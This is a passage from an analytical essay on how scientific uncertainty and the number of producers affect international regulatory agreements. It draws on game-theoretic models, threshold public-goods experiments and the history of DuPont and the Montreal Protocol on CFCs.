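Now suppose scientists discover that country A's θ is 0.2 and country B's is 0.8. The best joint plan is still for each to cut 1. But A would get −0.10 with the treaty and 0.18 without it, while B would get 1.10 with it and 0.48 without it. A will refuse to sign unless B pays it at least 0.28. Kolstad uses the size of this payment to measure how hard it is to agree, since governments find it politically difficult to pay one another. By that measure, agreement is easier on average before the scientists report.

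Uncertainty about the benefits does not always remove the need for payments. If one country's costs are more than twice the other's, the country with the lower costs has to do so much of the work that it still wants compensation.

With only two countries, Kolstad could not study whether some states would stay out and benefit from a treaty among the rest. Na and Shin (1998), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, had done this with three. Suppose that the countries' benefits per unit are 1, 2 and 3, that their costs are the same, and that those inside a treaty choose the cuts that are best for the members as a group. With the same payoff formula as before, the results are:

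| What a country knows about its benefit | Payoff if all three join | Payoff if it stays out and the other two join |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it expects 2 | 18 | 18 |
| It is 1 | 0 | 10.5 |
| It is 2 | 18 | 18 |
| It is 3 | 36 | 22.5 |

Before countries know how much each will benefit, none does better by leaving the treaty. Once they know, the country with the least to gain leaves and the three-country treaty collapses. Na and Shin concluded that negotiations are more likely to succeed the sooner they take place, and that better scientific information may even do harm.

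This result is fragile. The two payoffs in the first row are equal, so the treaty holds only if we assume that a country stays in when it has nothing to gain by leaving. With four countries that each expect 2, a member would get 32 and a country that left would get 38, so the full treaty would fail even behind the veil. Fujita extended the model to any number of countries in *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements* and found no significant difference between negotiating before and after countries learn their benefits.

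Finus and Pintassilgo, in a later paper with the same main title, *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, point out that the three countries in Na and Shin's model know the total benefit and are uncertain only about who will receive it. In Finus and Pintassilgo's own model, the case for ignorance is weaker in two situations. If the uncertainty is about the total, better science does not reveal any losers. If countries can pay one another, those that gain most can compensate the others.

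In the ozone negotiations, governments were unsure how much damage CFCs would do, but they had a good idea of what various controls would cost their own companies. The Americans and the Europeans each proposed the controls that suited them.

### Why uncertainty may hinder agreement

The economist Richard Cooper studied a century of public health agreements and reached the opposite conclusion from Young. Kolstad quotes him as saying that countries are unlikely to cooperate systematically "so long as costs are positive and benefits uncertain". Restraint usually meets both conditions, since its cost is visible today and its benefit is uncertain and comes later.

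The political scientist Keisuke Iida (1993) distinguished strategic uncertainty, where a negotiator does not know what kind of opponents she faces, from analytic uncertainty, where she does not know how the world works and therefore what she would gain from an agreement. In Kolstad's summary, Iida used a simple example to argue that analytic uncertainty tends to hold back cooperation. Young thought that much the same ignorance would help. Kolstad adds that other research on economic agreements between governments gives mixed results.

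One way to reconcile them is to ask whether governments share the same doubts. In Kolstad's model, both countries expect a benefit of 0.5 because neither knows anything more. Suppose instead that each interprets the evidence in its own favor, believing its own θ is 0.2 and the other's is 0.8. Each will then demand a payment of at least 0.28 from the other, so they will not agree, even though both might gain from a treaty. The economist Carsten Helm studied such disagreement in a 1998 model of the European talks on acid rain. Kolstad counts Helm's model as support for Young because uncertainty favors cooperation in its two-country example. But Helm also showed that governments can use scientific uncertainty to hide their interest in who pays.

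Uncertainty can therefore be a pretext. Finus and Pintassilgo (2013) say in *The role of uncertainty and learning for the success of international climate agreements* that it often provides "an excuse for remaining inactive". When President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in March 2001, he cited both the harm to American consumers and "the incomplete state of scientific knowledge". It is hard to know how much the second reason mattered, since the first might have been enough. A shared scientific assessment, like the one on ozone in 1986, makes the excuse less convincing but does not change the cost of taking action.

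### Knowledge of what crosses borders

The political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov thought researchers had reached contradictory conclusions because they treated scientific knowledge as a single thing. In *Knowledge, Power, and Interests in Environmental Regime Formation* (2003), he distinguished knowledge of a problem's extent, causes and consequences. He found that reliable knowledge of cross-border consequences mattered most for agreement, and that knowledge of extent and causes mattered much less.

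Deforestation is his clearest example of failure. Governments have had extensive information about how much forest the world is losing and why, but they have never agreed on a binding global treaty to stop it. They know much less about how deforestation in one country affects people in another. By contrast, the extent and cause of ozone loss were still in dispute when governments signed the Montreal Protocol, but few doubted that a thinner ozone layer would harm people in many countries, wherever the CFCs came from.

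A government cannot judge what another state's restraint is worth to it unless it knows how that state's behavior affects its own people. If the damage seems to stay inside the other country, the government has little reason to offer anything in return for restraint.

Dimitrov's comparison cannot show that knowledge made the difference, because forests and CFCs differ in other ways. Countries with large forests regarded them as a national resource and had farmers and timber companies to protect. CFCs were a small part of the economy, and companies expected to find substitutes. His distinction also leaves open what negotiators need to know about the consequences, which could be how bad the damage would be or how much pollution would cause it. Experimenters have tested these separately.

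### An experiment with a known and an unknown danger point

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany for *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*. The students played one of four versions of a game in groups of ten, with ten groups per version. The instructions did not mention climate change.

Each player could contribute up to 20 poker chips to a common pool. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the other ten cost €1 each. Every player received €0.05 for each chip in the pool, regardless of who had contributed it. If the pool fell short of a threshold, every player lost an average of €15. Each player had €11 to spend on chips and another €20 that could not be spent, so that nobody would lose their own money.

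In the simplest version, the players knew they needed 150 chips and would lose €15 each if they fell short. Under impact uncertainty, they still needed 150 chips, but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. Under threshold uncertainty, the loss was €15, but the number of chips needed could be anything from 100 to 200. In the last version, both amounts were uncertain. A computerized spinning wheel chose the unknown amounts after everyone had contributed, and every value in the range was equally likely.

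After five practice rounds in other groups, each player proposed a total for the group and pledged how much she would contribute herself. Everyone saw the proposals and pledges, but nobody had to keep to them. The players then contributed once, simultaneously and anonymously.

| What was uncertain | Average proposal for the group | Average pledges, added up | Average total contributed | Groups certain to avoid the loss |
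|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Chips needed | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm. The difference between eight and ten successes is too small to mean anything, and in each of the two groups that failed, a single player had contributed much less than she pledged. Uncertainty about the danger point did serious harm. One group reduced its chance of disaster to 93 per cent, and the other nine did not reduce theirs at all. When both the loss and the danger point were uncertain, three groups reduced the chance to 91, 86 and 80 per cent. All four of these groups still suffered the disaster when the wheel was spun.

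Players who did not know the danger point proposed and pledged more than the others, then contributed about half as much. In a questionnaire, many said they had proposed what seemed a realistic target or had wanted to encourage others to contribute. When the danger point was known, 98 per cent of players contributed at least what they had pledged, but when it was unknown, 82 per cent contributed less than they had pledged.

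### Why the unknown danger point changed the game

The published payoffs explain most of this. Suppose a player knows that the group needs 150 chips and expects the other nine to contribute 15 each, or 135 in total. Her own 15 chips cost €6, ten at €0.10 and five at €1. If she holds back even one, she saves at most €1 and loses €15. She should contribute if she trusts the others to do so, but if she expects them to contribute nothing, she should contribute nothing too, because she cannot reach 150 alone. This is a coordination game, and the pledges helped the players trust one another. Making the loss uncertain, between €10 and €20, hardly changes the calculation, since even €10 is much more than the €6 she could save by contributing nothing.

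Now suppose that the danger point could be anywhere from 100 to 200 and that the group's total is within that range. One more expensive chip still costs its buyer €1. It brings her the usual €0.05 and reduces the chance of losing €15 by one percentage point, which is worth another €0.15 to her, so she gets back €0.20. Each of the other nine players also gets €0.20, so the chip is worth €2 to the group but less than its price to the buyer, which makes this a prisoners' dilemma.

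To be safe, all ten players would have to contribute all 20 of their chips. Each would pay €11 and receive €10, which is far better than losing €15. But if everyone else contributed fully, a player who kept her ten expensive chips would save €10 and give up only €2.

Most players contributed something, although a purely selfish player would have expected the others to give nothing and given nothing too. Many bought only the ten cheap chips. If everyone had done this, the group's total would have been 100, and disaster would still have been certain. The average group total was even lower. Most of these groups therefore paid for chips without making themselves any safer.

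### How narrow the range must be

The same arithmetic gives the amount of uncertainty at which cooperation should break down. If the danger point may lie anywhere in a range of R chips, one chip within the range reduces the chance of the loss by 1/R. An expensive chip pays for itself if

15/R + 0.05 > 1,

which means that R must be less than 15/0.95, or about 15.8. For the group as a whole, the chip returns ten times as much, so it is worth buying as long as R is below 300. Between 15.8 and 300, the group would gain from the chip but its buyer would lose.

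In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested the prediction on 500 students, using five ranges all centered on 150 chips.

| Chips needed | Return to the buyer on an expensive chip within the range | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who contributed what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | No range | 8 of 10 | 98% |
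| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Only the range of 10 chips produced any complete successes, and the other six groups in that version had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping the loss. When the range was 20 chips, all ten groups failed. As the theory predicted, cooperation broke down between 10 and 20 chips rather than declining gradually as uncertainty grew. The results for exactly 150 chips and for the widest range match the 2012 results, so they may come from the same groups and should not count as independent confirmation.

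The figure of 15.8 chips applies only to this game. In general, the players can tolerate a range of X/(c − b), where X is the loss to each player, c is the cost of the last unit of restraint and b is the ordinary benefit that one unit brings to each player. If the loss were €150, they could tolerate a range of 158 chips. A worse disaster or cheaper restraint can therefore make up for poorer knowledge of the danger point, at least in theory. For a real treaty, someone would have to estimate all three for each state.

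The players also knew that every value in the range was equally likely, which governments may not know. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014), in *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, withheld the probabilities from some of their players. They asked one student to distribute 52 balls among 13 possible danger points however he or she liked, and drew a ball at the end of the session to set the danger point. The others knew the procedure but not how many balls each danger point had. Knight called unknown probabilities of this kind uncertainty, as opposed to risk, and they damaged cooperation more than a range with known probabilities did. Regulators of a new technology such as frontier AI may not know the probabilities either, or may not even have a range.

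### Can a late warning rescue cooperation?

If cooperation depends on how well people know the danger point, scientists might help a failing negotiation succeed by locating that point more precisely. In the 2014 experiment, the range each group faced stayed the same throughout the game. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested what happens when players get better information halfway through.

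In one experiment, 240 people from the University of Western Australia played in 40 groups of six. Each player started with $40 and could pay $0, $2 or $4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the account was below the danger point at the end, every player lost 90 per cent of their remaining money. Players made proposals and pledges before the first and sixth rounds, and could see what everyone had paid.

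Ten groups knew they needed $120. The other 30 knew only that the danger point was between $0 and $240. Before the sixth round, ten of these groups unexpectedly learned that it was between $84 and $156 (within 30 per cent of $120). Another ten learned that it was between $108 and $132 (within 10 per cent), and the last ten learned nothing new.

| What the group knew | Average total paid | Groups that reached $120 | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
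|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | $119 | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 3 of 10 | 42% |
| $84 to $156 from round six | $109 | 4 of 10 | 38% |
| $108 to $132 from round six | $124 | 7 of 10 | 61% |

The less precise warning made no clear difference. After the more precise one, players paid significantly more in the second half of the game than players who had received no warning. The number of groups that reached $120 rose from three to seven, but with only ten groups in each version, that increase could easily be due to chance. Hurlstone and colleagues think a larger experiment would have confirmed the increase.

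Even after the precise warning, only two groups in ten paid the $132 that would have made them completely safe. If each player had paid $20, each would have had $20 left but an even chance of losing most of it, and so would have kept $11 on average. If each had paid $22, each would have kept $18 for certain. But if the other five paid $22, a player who paid only $20 could expect to keep $18.50, because the group would still have a 92 per cent chance of avoiding the loss. The range in the warning was still too wide to remove this small incentive to free-ride.

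Groups with no warning did better here than in the 2012 experiment, where they had almost no chance of avoiding the loss. One reason may be that they played ten rounds and could respond to one another's payments. Another is that the range started at $0, so every dollar reduced the risk, whereas the first 100 chips in the earlier game did not. The low success rate also makes cooperation look worse than it was. With a range of $0 to $240, full safety would have cost the players everything they had. The best plan for the group was to pay about $107 and accept a 56 per cent chance of disaster, and groups paid $101 on average.

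### How far the experiments apply to governments

Most of the players were students playing for about €15 or $20. Governments have expert advice and years to negotiate, but they also answer to voters and companies that may object to the cost. Nobody knows whether these differences would make governments better or worse at the game. Each result also comes from about ten groups, so the large contrasts are more reliable than the small ones.

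Barrett and Dannenberg see the same pattern in the climate negotiations. In the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, governments recognized a 2°C limit on warming, then pledged emissions cuts too small to meet it. This fits the experiment, but states would also pledge too little in an ordinary prisoners' dilemma with no danger point.

The players in these experiments had the same money, costs and potential losses, so none of them could discover that she was the one who would lose from the agreement. The results therefore cannot settle the dispute over the veil of uncertainty, which is about who gains and who loses. States might agree on a rule more easily because they do not know who will need it most, and then fail to comply because they do not know where the danger point is.

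The players under impact uncertainty also knew that missing the target would lose them at least €10. Governments considering CFCs in the early 1980s faced a more serious doubt, because the damage might have been trivial. In an earlier experiment by the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues, missing the target brought a loss only with some probability, and groups often failed to reach it. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that groups succeed when they can communicate and when preventing the loss costs little compared with the loss itself. If the chance of harm is small, the expected loss may be too small to meet the second condition.

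Finally, players could not punish anyone who broke a pledge. The only deterrent was the risk of crossing the danger point, and it was weak because one player's decision might not affect whether the group crossed it. Governments can add penalties, such as the trade limits in the Montreal Protocol, and these can work even if nobody knows where the danger point lies.

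## Does a small number of producers make agreement easier?

An agreement is easier to negotiate and check when there are only a few producers, but a small group is also better at resisting one. Which effect is stronger depends mostly on whether the producers expect to gain or lose from the agreed limit, and two producers in the same industry may expect opposite results.

### Negotiating, checking and punishing

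Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, gave three reasons why cooperation becomes harder as the number of states grows. The same reasons apply to firms.

The first is the effort of bargaining. Each party has to find out what the others want and look for terms that everyone can accept. Since n parties form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, three producers form 3 pairs and twenty form 190. Oye compares the Cuban missile crisis, in which two governments had to cooperate, with the crisis of 1914, in which it was far harder even to identify who mattered and what they wanted.

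Second, a larger group is more likely to include an unreliable government. A government may care little about the future, be too weak at home to keep its promises, or be unable to tell whether others are keeping theirs. If each government has an independent 95 per cent chance of being reliable, the chance that all of them are is 90 per cent for two governments and 36 per cent for twenty.

Third, cheating is harder to punish when there are many producers. If one of two producers breaks the agreement, the other can resume production and hurt only the cheater. If one of twenty breaks it, a producer that resumes production also hurts the eighteen that complied, and they may abandon the agreement too. Oye thought a regime could help by organizing penalties against the violator alone. The Montreal Protocol's trade limits did this to countries that ignored its controls.

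Cheating is also easier to detect when there are few producers. Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, noted that enforcement usually depends on whether anyone can observe individual choices or only the total. Suppose two producers agree to emit 50 tonnes each, and air measurements show 130. The one that kept its word knows the other emitted 80. With twenty producers, a total above the agreed limit would show that somebody had cheated but not who. Inspectors would have to visit the factories, and then the number of sites matters more than the number of firms. One company with forty small plants may be harder to inspect than four companies with one large plant each.

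Governments sometimes try to get these advantages by negotiating with only a few others. Oye warned that this usually reduces what they can gain, and that for some purposes it does not work at all. A country can open its market to one partner and keep it closed to the rest. But if several countries embargo sales of a military technology to an enemy, a single outside supplier can defeat the embargo. Limits on a dangerous technology have the same weakness when an outsider could quickly supply the whole market, so negotiators then have to count everyone who could soon become a producer as well as current producers.

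### A larger share of the benefit

The economist Mancur Olson gave another reason to expect more from small groups. He studied collective goods, which a group cannot withhold from any of its members once someone has provided them. A clean lake is a collective good for the people who live around it, and each of them would like the others to pay for it.

Olson's condition for when someone will pay anyway is simple. If the good costs C and is worth V to the whole group, a member who receives a fraction F of the benefit gains by paying the entire cost if

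F × V > C.

Suppose that cleaning the lake costs 10 and brings a total benefit of 40. Anyone who gets more than a quarter of the benefit would pay for the cleaning alone. A hotel that gets 60 per cent would spend 10 to gain 24. If the benefit were divided equally among forty households, each would gain only 1, and none would pay for the cleaning alone.

Olson concluded that small groups are more likely to provide themselves with collective goods, especially if one member has a much larger stake than the rest, but that they usually provide too little. The hotel will stop paying for more cleaning once the added cost exceeds its 60 per cent share of the added benefit. Its neighbors already enjoy the cleaning it has paid for, so they may contribute nothing. Keohane (1982) applied the point to countries in *The demand for international regimes*, arguing that those that are large relative to the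 whole group have more reason both to provide collective goods and to organize others to do so.

### The smallest viable coalition

Few producers have so large a stake that they would limit themselves alone. Schelling asked how many would have to do so together. For a prisoners' dilemma among many people with the same payoffs, he defined k as the size of the smallest viable coalition, whose members gain by cooperating even though the rest take advantage of them.

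In the earlier dilemma, a state that holds back loses 3 and gives every state 2. So k is 2, because two states that hold back each receive 4 and lose 3. The states outside the coalition receive 4 and lose nothing, so each member would still prefer to leave. A coalition of size k is worth forming, but it needs a contract or a penalty to keep its members from leaving.

To see how the number of producers affects k, suppose that equal-sized producers together make 100 units of a harmful product. Each unit a producer stops making costs it 1 and prevents harm of 2, which all the producers would have shared equally. A producer joins the coalition by stopping all production.

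| Number of producers | Units made by each | Smallest viable coalition | Net gain of a member | Gain of an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 3 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 100 | 1 | 51 | 0.02 | 1.02 |

In every row, the coalition needs more than half of the producers. If there are four producers, three must agree, and together they make 75 of the 100 units. If there are a hundred, 51 must agree, and they make 51 units. Concentration therefore reduces the number of producers that must agree, but not the share of the industry that must hold back.

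Schelling warned that the number of producers outside an agreement sometimes matters more than k. Sailors who want a lighthouse need enough contributors to spread the cost, however many other ships pass by. But if whalers want to save the whales, enough unrestricted whalers could make restraint worthless for everyone else. Most limits on a technology are closer to the whaling case. Suppose the fourth producer in the first row of the table responds to the coalition by doubling its output to 50. Total output then falls by 50 instead of 75, and each member pays 25 to avoid harm worth 25, so the coalition of three is no longer worth forming.

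### How a few firms can block a limit

Olson's argument applies to anything a group wants, and an industry may want to prevent a treaty. Suppose a limit would cost four firms $100 million each and save 100 million people $10 each. If a $50 million political campaign could defeat the limit, any one firm would gain by paying for it alone. No citizen would spend more than $10 to support the limit, and one person's $10 would make no noticeable difference. The firms could therefore defeat the limit even though it would save the public $1 billion and cost the firms $400 million.

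Olson thought business was so well represented in American politics because small groups organize more easily than large ones. Of 1,247 organizations in a congressional index of lobbies from the late 1940s, 825 represented business. These figures don't measure how often the groups got their way. Large groups can also organize if they offer members something besides political influence. American doctors joined their medical association partly for its journals and its help with malpractice suits. People who want a limit on a new technology have a better chance of getting it if such organizations already exist.

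Firms also have information that regulators need. A government considering a ban has to know whether a substitute would work, how long conversion would take and what it would cost. Usually only the manufacturers know, and those who oppose the ban have a reason to exaggerate the difficulties. If there are many competitors, one of them may contradict the others in the hope of selling the substitute. Three or four firms can more easily give the same account, and the regulator has fewer sources to check it against.

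A concentrated industry may also avoid binding rules by offering voluntary ones. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, model consumers who find political action costly, and conclude that firms can discourage them from it through voluntary restraint. Suppose a law would be worth 50 to consumers and campaigning for it would cost them 30, so they would campaign. If the firms first adopted voluntary measures worth 21, a law would add only 29, and the campaign would no longer be worthwhile. Consumers would gain 21 instead of the 20 left after campaigning for the law, but there would be no binding rule. A few firms can coordinate such an offer more easily than a few hundred, so a small number of producers may lead to voluntary restraint without an agreement between governments.

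Finally, a firm may be too important for its own government to restrain. If one company provides a large share of a country's exports, tax revenue or military equipment, officials may treat its losses as the nation's and refuse a treaty on its behalf. *A theory of international technology regulation* (Rabitz, 2025) gives the example of genetically modified crops. Governments with strong domestic producers prefer rules that do not interfere with exports, while those with weak producers prefer precautionary rules.

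### When regulation benefits the regulated

The first case assumes that producers would gain from restraint if they could rely on one another, while the second assumes that they would lose from it. In *Self-Interest and Environmental Management*, Oye and Maxwell (1994) examined this difference in environmental cases and found that regulation works best when it brings tangible benefits to those it regulates.

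They call the favorable situation "Stiglerian", after the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries often seek regulation for their own advantage. The regulated firms gain, and the costs are spread thinly across everyone else. The firms lobby for the rules and defend them afterwards, so the rules tend to last. In an "Olsonian" situation, the benefits are spread across the public and the costs fall on a few firms. These concentrated producers are also influential, but they oppose the rules and fight harder than the public does, and the rules tend to be unstable.

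A limit on output can benefit producers by making their product scarce. Suppose the price rises by 4 per cent for every 1 per cent fall in supply. If one of twenty equal firms cuts its output by 10 per cent, total supply falls by 0.5 per cent and the price rises by 2 per cent, so the firm's revenue drops by about 8 per cent (0.9 × 1.02 = 0.918). If a treaty makes all twenty cut their output by 10 per cent, the price rises by about 40 per cent and each firm's revenue grows by about 26 per cent (0.9 × 1.4 = 1.26), as it would if they had formed a cartel. An industry of twenty firms may gain more from such a treaty than a monopolist, who has already restricted output to raise the price. But the gain lasts only as long as outsiders cannot enter the market, and it disappears if the limit becomes a ban.

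Oye and Maxwell suggest compensating firms that would lose. In the example of the four firms, the public could give them $410 million for their $400 million loss and still be $590 million better off. A government can raise the money through taxes, but no international authority can tax the citizens of several countries. Governments therefore have to agree on who pays, as they did for the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund. Compensation gives firms another reason to exaggerate their costs.

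Oye and Maxwell's finding concerns how well regulation works and how stable it is. Stable regulation may not protect the public well, because producers who benefit from a limit may want it to be just strict enough to keep out their rivals.

### An illustration with three firms

What a firm expects to gain from a ban often depends on the substitute. Suppose that a government plans to ban a product, and that every customer will then have to buy the substitute. A firm should support the ban if

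s × M − K > P,

where s is the share of the substitute market that it expects, M is the total profit available in that market, K is the cost of converting its business, and P is its present profit. All the amounts cover the same period.

The figures below are invented. Three firms share a current profit of 100, the substitute market is worth 120, and conversion costs each firm 10.

| Firm | Share now | Profit now | Share of substitute market | Profit after the ban | Change |
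|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 50% | 50 | 60% | 72 − 10 = 62 | +12 |
| Middle | 30% | 30 | 10% | 12 − 10 = 2 | −28 |
| Smallest | 20% | 20 | 30% | 36 − 10 = 26 | +6 |

The largest firm should support the ban and the middle one should oppose it, even though both are in the same industry and so face the same concentration (a Herfindahl index of 3,800). Someone who knew only the number of firms and their current market shares could not predict which side either would take.

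The largest firm expects to earn more from the substitute than from the old product, but it needs the ban to create a market for the substitute. As long as the old product is legal, customers may prefer it because it is cheaper or because they already own equipment that uses it.

Two of the three firms gain, but the industry's total profit falls from 100 to 90 because the three conversions cost 30 and the market grows by only 20. The two winners together gain 18, so fully compensating the middle firm for its loss of 28 would require another 10 from the public. Because the middle firm stands to lose more than the other two stand to gain, it may also spend more on lobbying than both of them.

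Small changes in the assumptions can reverse a firm's position. If the substitute market were worth 80, all three firms would lose. If it were worth 120 but shares stayed the same, the largest would break even and the other two would lose. The largest firm would also oppose the ban if its conversion costs were above 22. In their work on the economic impacts of regulation, Leone and Jackson stress that firms differ in how easily they can change their equipment, manufacturing and marketing.

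The largest firm must also be confident that the substitute will work. Suppose it must spend the 10 on conversion before it finds out, and will earn nothing if the substitute fails. If it puts the chance of success at q, it expects 72q − 10, which is more than its present 50 only if q is above 83 per cent. A firm may therefore oppose a ban for years and then support it soon after its laboratory succeeds, even though the number of producers and the evidence of harm have not changed. The histories of CFCs, leaded petrol and other chemicals can be used to check whether producers behave this way.

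### When a few states have the technology

Technological capacity can also be concentrated in a few states, and Rabitz argues that this makes agreement harder. He defines technological capacity as a state's ability to create costs and benefits with the technologies it controls, which depends on its infrastructure, expertise and property rights. If only a few states have a technology, they receive most of the benefits, while some of the risks fall on states without it. States with high capacity want to continue with the technology, while those with low capacity want protection from it. Their preferences are further apart when capacity is more unevenly distributed.

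Rabitz finds this pattern in several fields. States with nuclear weapons tend to oppose disarmament initiatives that other states support. States with strong cyberwarfare capabilities are less interested in controls. Countries with advanced space programs want rules that let them keep the profits of space exploration, while countries without such programs want a share. In synthetic biology, which redesigns living organisms, a handful of industrialized countries and China do most of the research. The United States has avoided international rules that would burden its companies, while countries with little capacity ask for access to the technology or protection from its risks. In a separate summary, Rabitz adds that preferences move closer together as more countries adopt a technology, although by then other obstacles may have grown.

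These examples show that capacity and preferences often go together, but not always. The United States was home to the largest CFC producer, yet it asked for deeper cuts than Britain and France, which also produced CFCs. Rabitz's argument applies best where the producing state expects to keep the profits and the harm to fall on other countries. It applies less well where that state's own people would suffer too, or where its companies hope to sell the substitute.

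Rabitz also acknowledges a long tradition of argument on the other side, which holds that a small group of powerful states may create rules that benefit everyone. In the 1970s, "hegemonic stability theory" held that an open world economy depended on a single dominant state large enough to maintain it for everyone else, like the hotel that pays to clean the lake. Gowa (1989) reports in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups* that critics attacked the theory's assumptions about free trade, public goods and the kind of group involved. One of them, the political scientist Duncan Snidal, used simple formal models to show that the dominant state's decline might even improve matters. A few large states can form a coalition of Schelling's size k, so no single state has to do everything. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* describes the Group of Seven rich countries as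 such a coalition, which steadies the world economy.

The two positions are compatible because they can apply to different cases, depending on who bears the harm. In the table of equal producers above, the harm fell entirely on the producers, so any coalition of more than half of them was worthwhile. If only 40 per cent of it fell on them and the rest on other countries, they would give up 100 by stopping production altogether and avoid harm of 80. Even a coalition of every producer would lose 20, so no coalition is viable, whether there are a hundred producers or two. Oye calls a situation with no possible mutual gain "Deadlock", and advises checking for it before asking why states failed to cooperate.

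Outsiders could still change the result by paying the producers to agree. An agreement would spare the outsiders harm of 120, so they could pay the producers 30 and still gain 90. Rabitz suggests a similar exchange without money, in which states make concessions on unrelated matters that are worth more to the other side than to themselves. But such bargains make negotiations more complex, and there may be too many outsiders to agree on who should pay.

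### Few firms and few states

A few firms may be spread over many states, and even when there are few firms and few states, the result can depend on which firms share a government. Suppose the three firms from the earlier example are in two countries, A and B, and the ban would spare each country harm worth 20.

| Firms in country A | Firm in country B | A's gain from the ban | B's gain from the ban |
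|---|---|---|---|
| Largest and middle | Smallest | 12 − 28 + 20 = 4 | 6 + 20 = 26 |
| Largest and smallest | Middle | 12 + 6 + 20 = 38 | −28 + 20 = −8 |

In the first row, both countries gain, and a government that weighs all its firms and citizens equally should sign. The middle firm would still lobby against the ban, but a domestic competitor would lobby for it. In the second row, nobody in B's industry gains, and B as a whole loses. The firms, their profits and the harm are the same in both rows, and only two governments are negotiating in each, but in the second row B will refuse to sign unless A pays it at least 8.

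## When have producers accepted binding limits?

The large makers of CFCs accepted binding limits when they expected to sell the replacements, which few customers would buy while CFCs were legal and cheap. Some other chemical industries with just as few producers resisted limits for decades. The makers of the pesticide methyl bromide and of the lead additive in petrol had no replacement of their own that could earn them as much.

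### How DuPont came to support a treaty

In the mid-1980s fewer than half a dozen companies dominated CFC production (Maxwell and Briscoe 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). DuPont had half of the American market and 27 per cent of the world market in 1985, according to Smith (1998). Its main rivals were Allied Signal in the United States, ICI in Britain, Atochem in France and Montefluos in Italy. CFCs brought DuPont about $600 million a year, only 2 per cent of its sales. The patents had expired in the 1940s, and profit margins were low.

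DuPont opposed regulation for more than a decade. After Molina and Rowland published their theory in 1974, the company and its competitors spent $3–5 million on ozone research, and DuPont asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results. Its spokesmen warned that CFC-related industries contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed 200,000 people. Greenpeace quotes the company's chairman as telling a trade magazine in 1975 that the theory was "utter nonsense". But in the same years, DuPont promised in newspaper advertisements and before Congress to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health.

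In 1975, before regulators acted, Johnson Wax, which made household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. Other companies followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont and other American producers then lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market because of the American aerosol ban, and were left with idle factories. ICI and Atochem kept selling CFCs for sprays because their governments had refused to ban them. When the EPA proposed wider controls in 1980, DuPont helped to found a lobby, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, and began to argue that any further controls should be international.

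DuPont had looked for CFC substitutes in the late 1970s. Falkner says it spent some $70 million on the search in the second half of the decade, while Smith gives only $3–4 million a year. Both say the work later stopped. The company's scientists had found several candidates, but all were too toxic or too expensive, and customers had no reason to pay more while CFCs were available.

In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, used models and assumptions like those of the international ozone assessment to estimate the effects of growing production. They found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario and concluded that production should not rise above its existing level. Senior managers agreed. DuPont let the Alliance announce its new position first, then called for international limits that September.

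DuPont preferred a transition away from CFCs over 20 to 30 years, while the EPA wanted to eliminate them within ten. DuPont supported the 50 per cent cut in the Montreal Protocol because it expected American regulators to impose stricter limits if there was no treaty. It did so only after American officials had assured it that European companies would gain no advantage.

Six months after the Montreal Protocol was signed, DuPont still opposed deeper cuts. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied to senators who had asked the company to stop making CFCs. He wrote that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions" (the letter is reproduced in *Du Pont*, a Greenpeace paper). The NASA panel's report on ozone loss in the northern hemisphere came out on 15 March. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry, and he and Steed recommended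 that DuPont give up CFCs. The company announced on 24 March that it would.

### The European producers

European companies suspected that DuPont supported a treaty because it had secretly found a good substitute. They reluctantly accepted a limit on world production, but only one that left room for some growth. Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations. Shortly after the signing, all the leading producers said they would work with it.

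The German company Hoechst then moved ahead of the others. In December 1988, after a parliamentary commission had called for a 95 per cent cut, Hoechst announced that it would eventually stop making CFCs. In April 1989 it set a deadline of 1995, and in 1994 it became the first chemical company to complete its phase-out. CFCs brought in about DM 200 million a year, only 0.5 per cent of its turnover, and Hoechst was already shifting from cheap bulk chemicals to more profitable specialties. Greenpeace was campaigning against the company, but Falkner points out that Hoechst made its decision well before the campaign peaked in the summer of 1989.

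Governments often took the position that suited their own producers. In 1990 the European Community wanted to end the use of CFCs by 1997, which Hoechst could manage, while the United States preferred 2000 because DuPont doubted that it could stop sooner. In 1992 the parties discussed hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to ozone than CFCs and had become a common replacement for them. DuPont and Atochem were the leading producers of HCFCs. The United States and France had been opponents in 1987, but now the United States, with French support, won permission to use HCFCs in air conditioning for large buildings until 2030. Most other European governments wanted an earlier end.

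### Four readings of DuPont's decision

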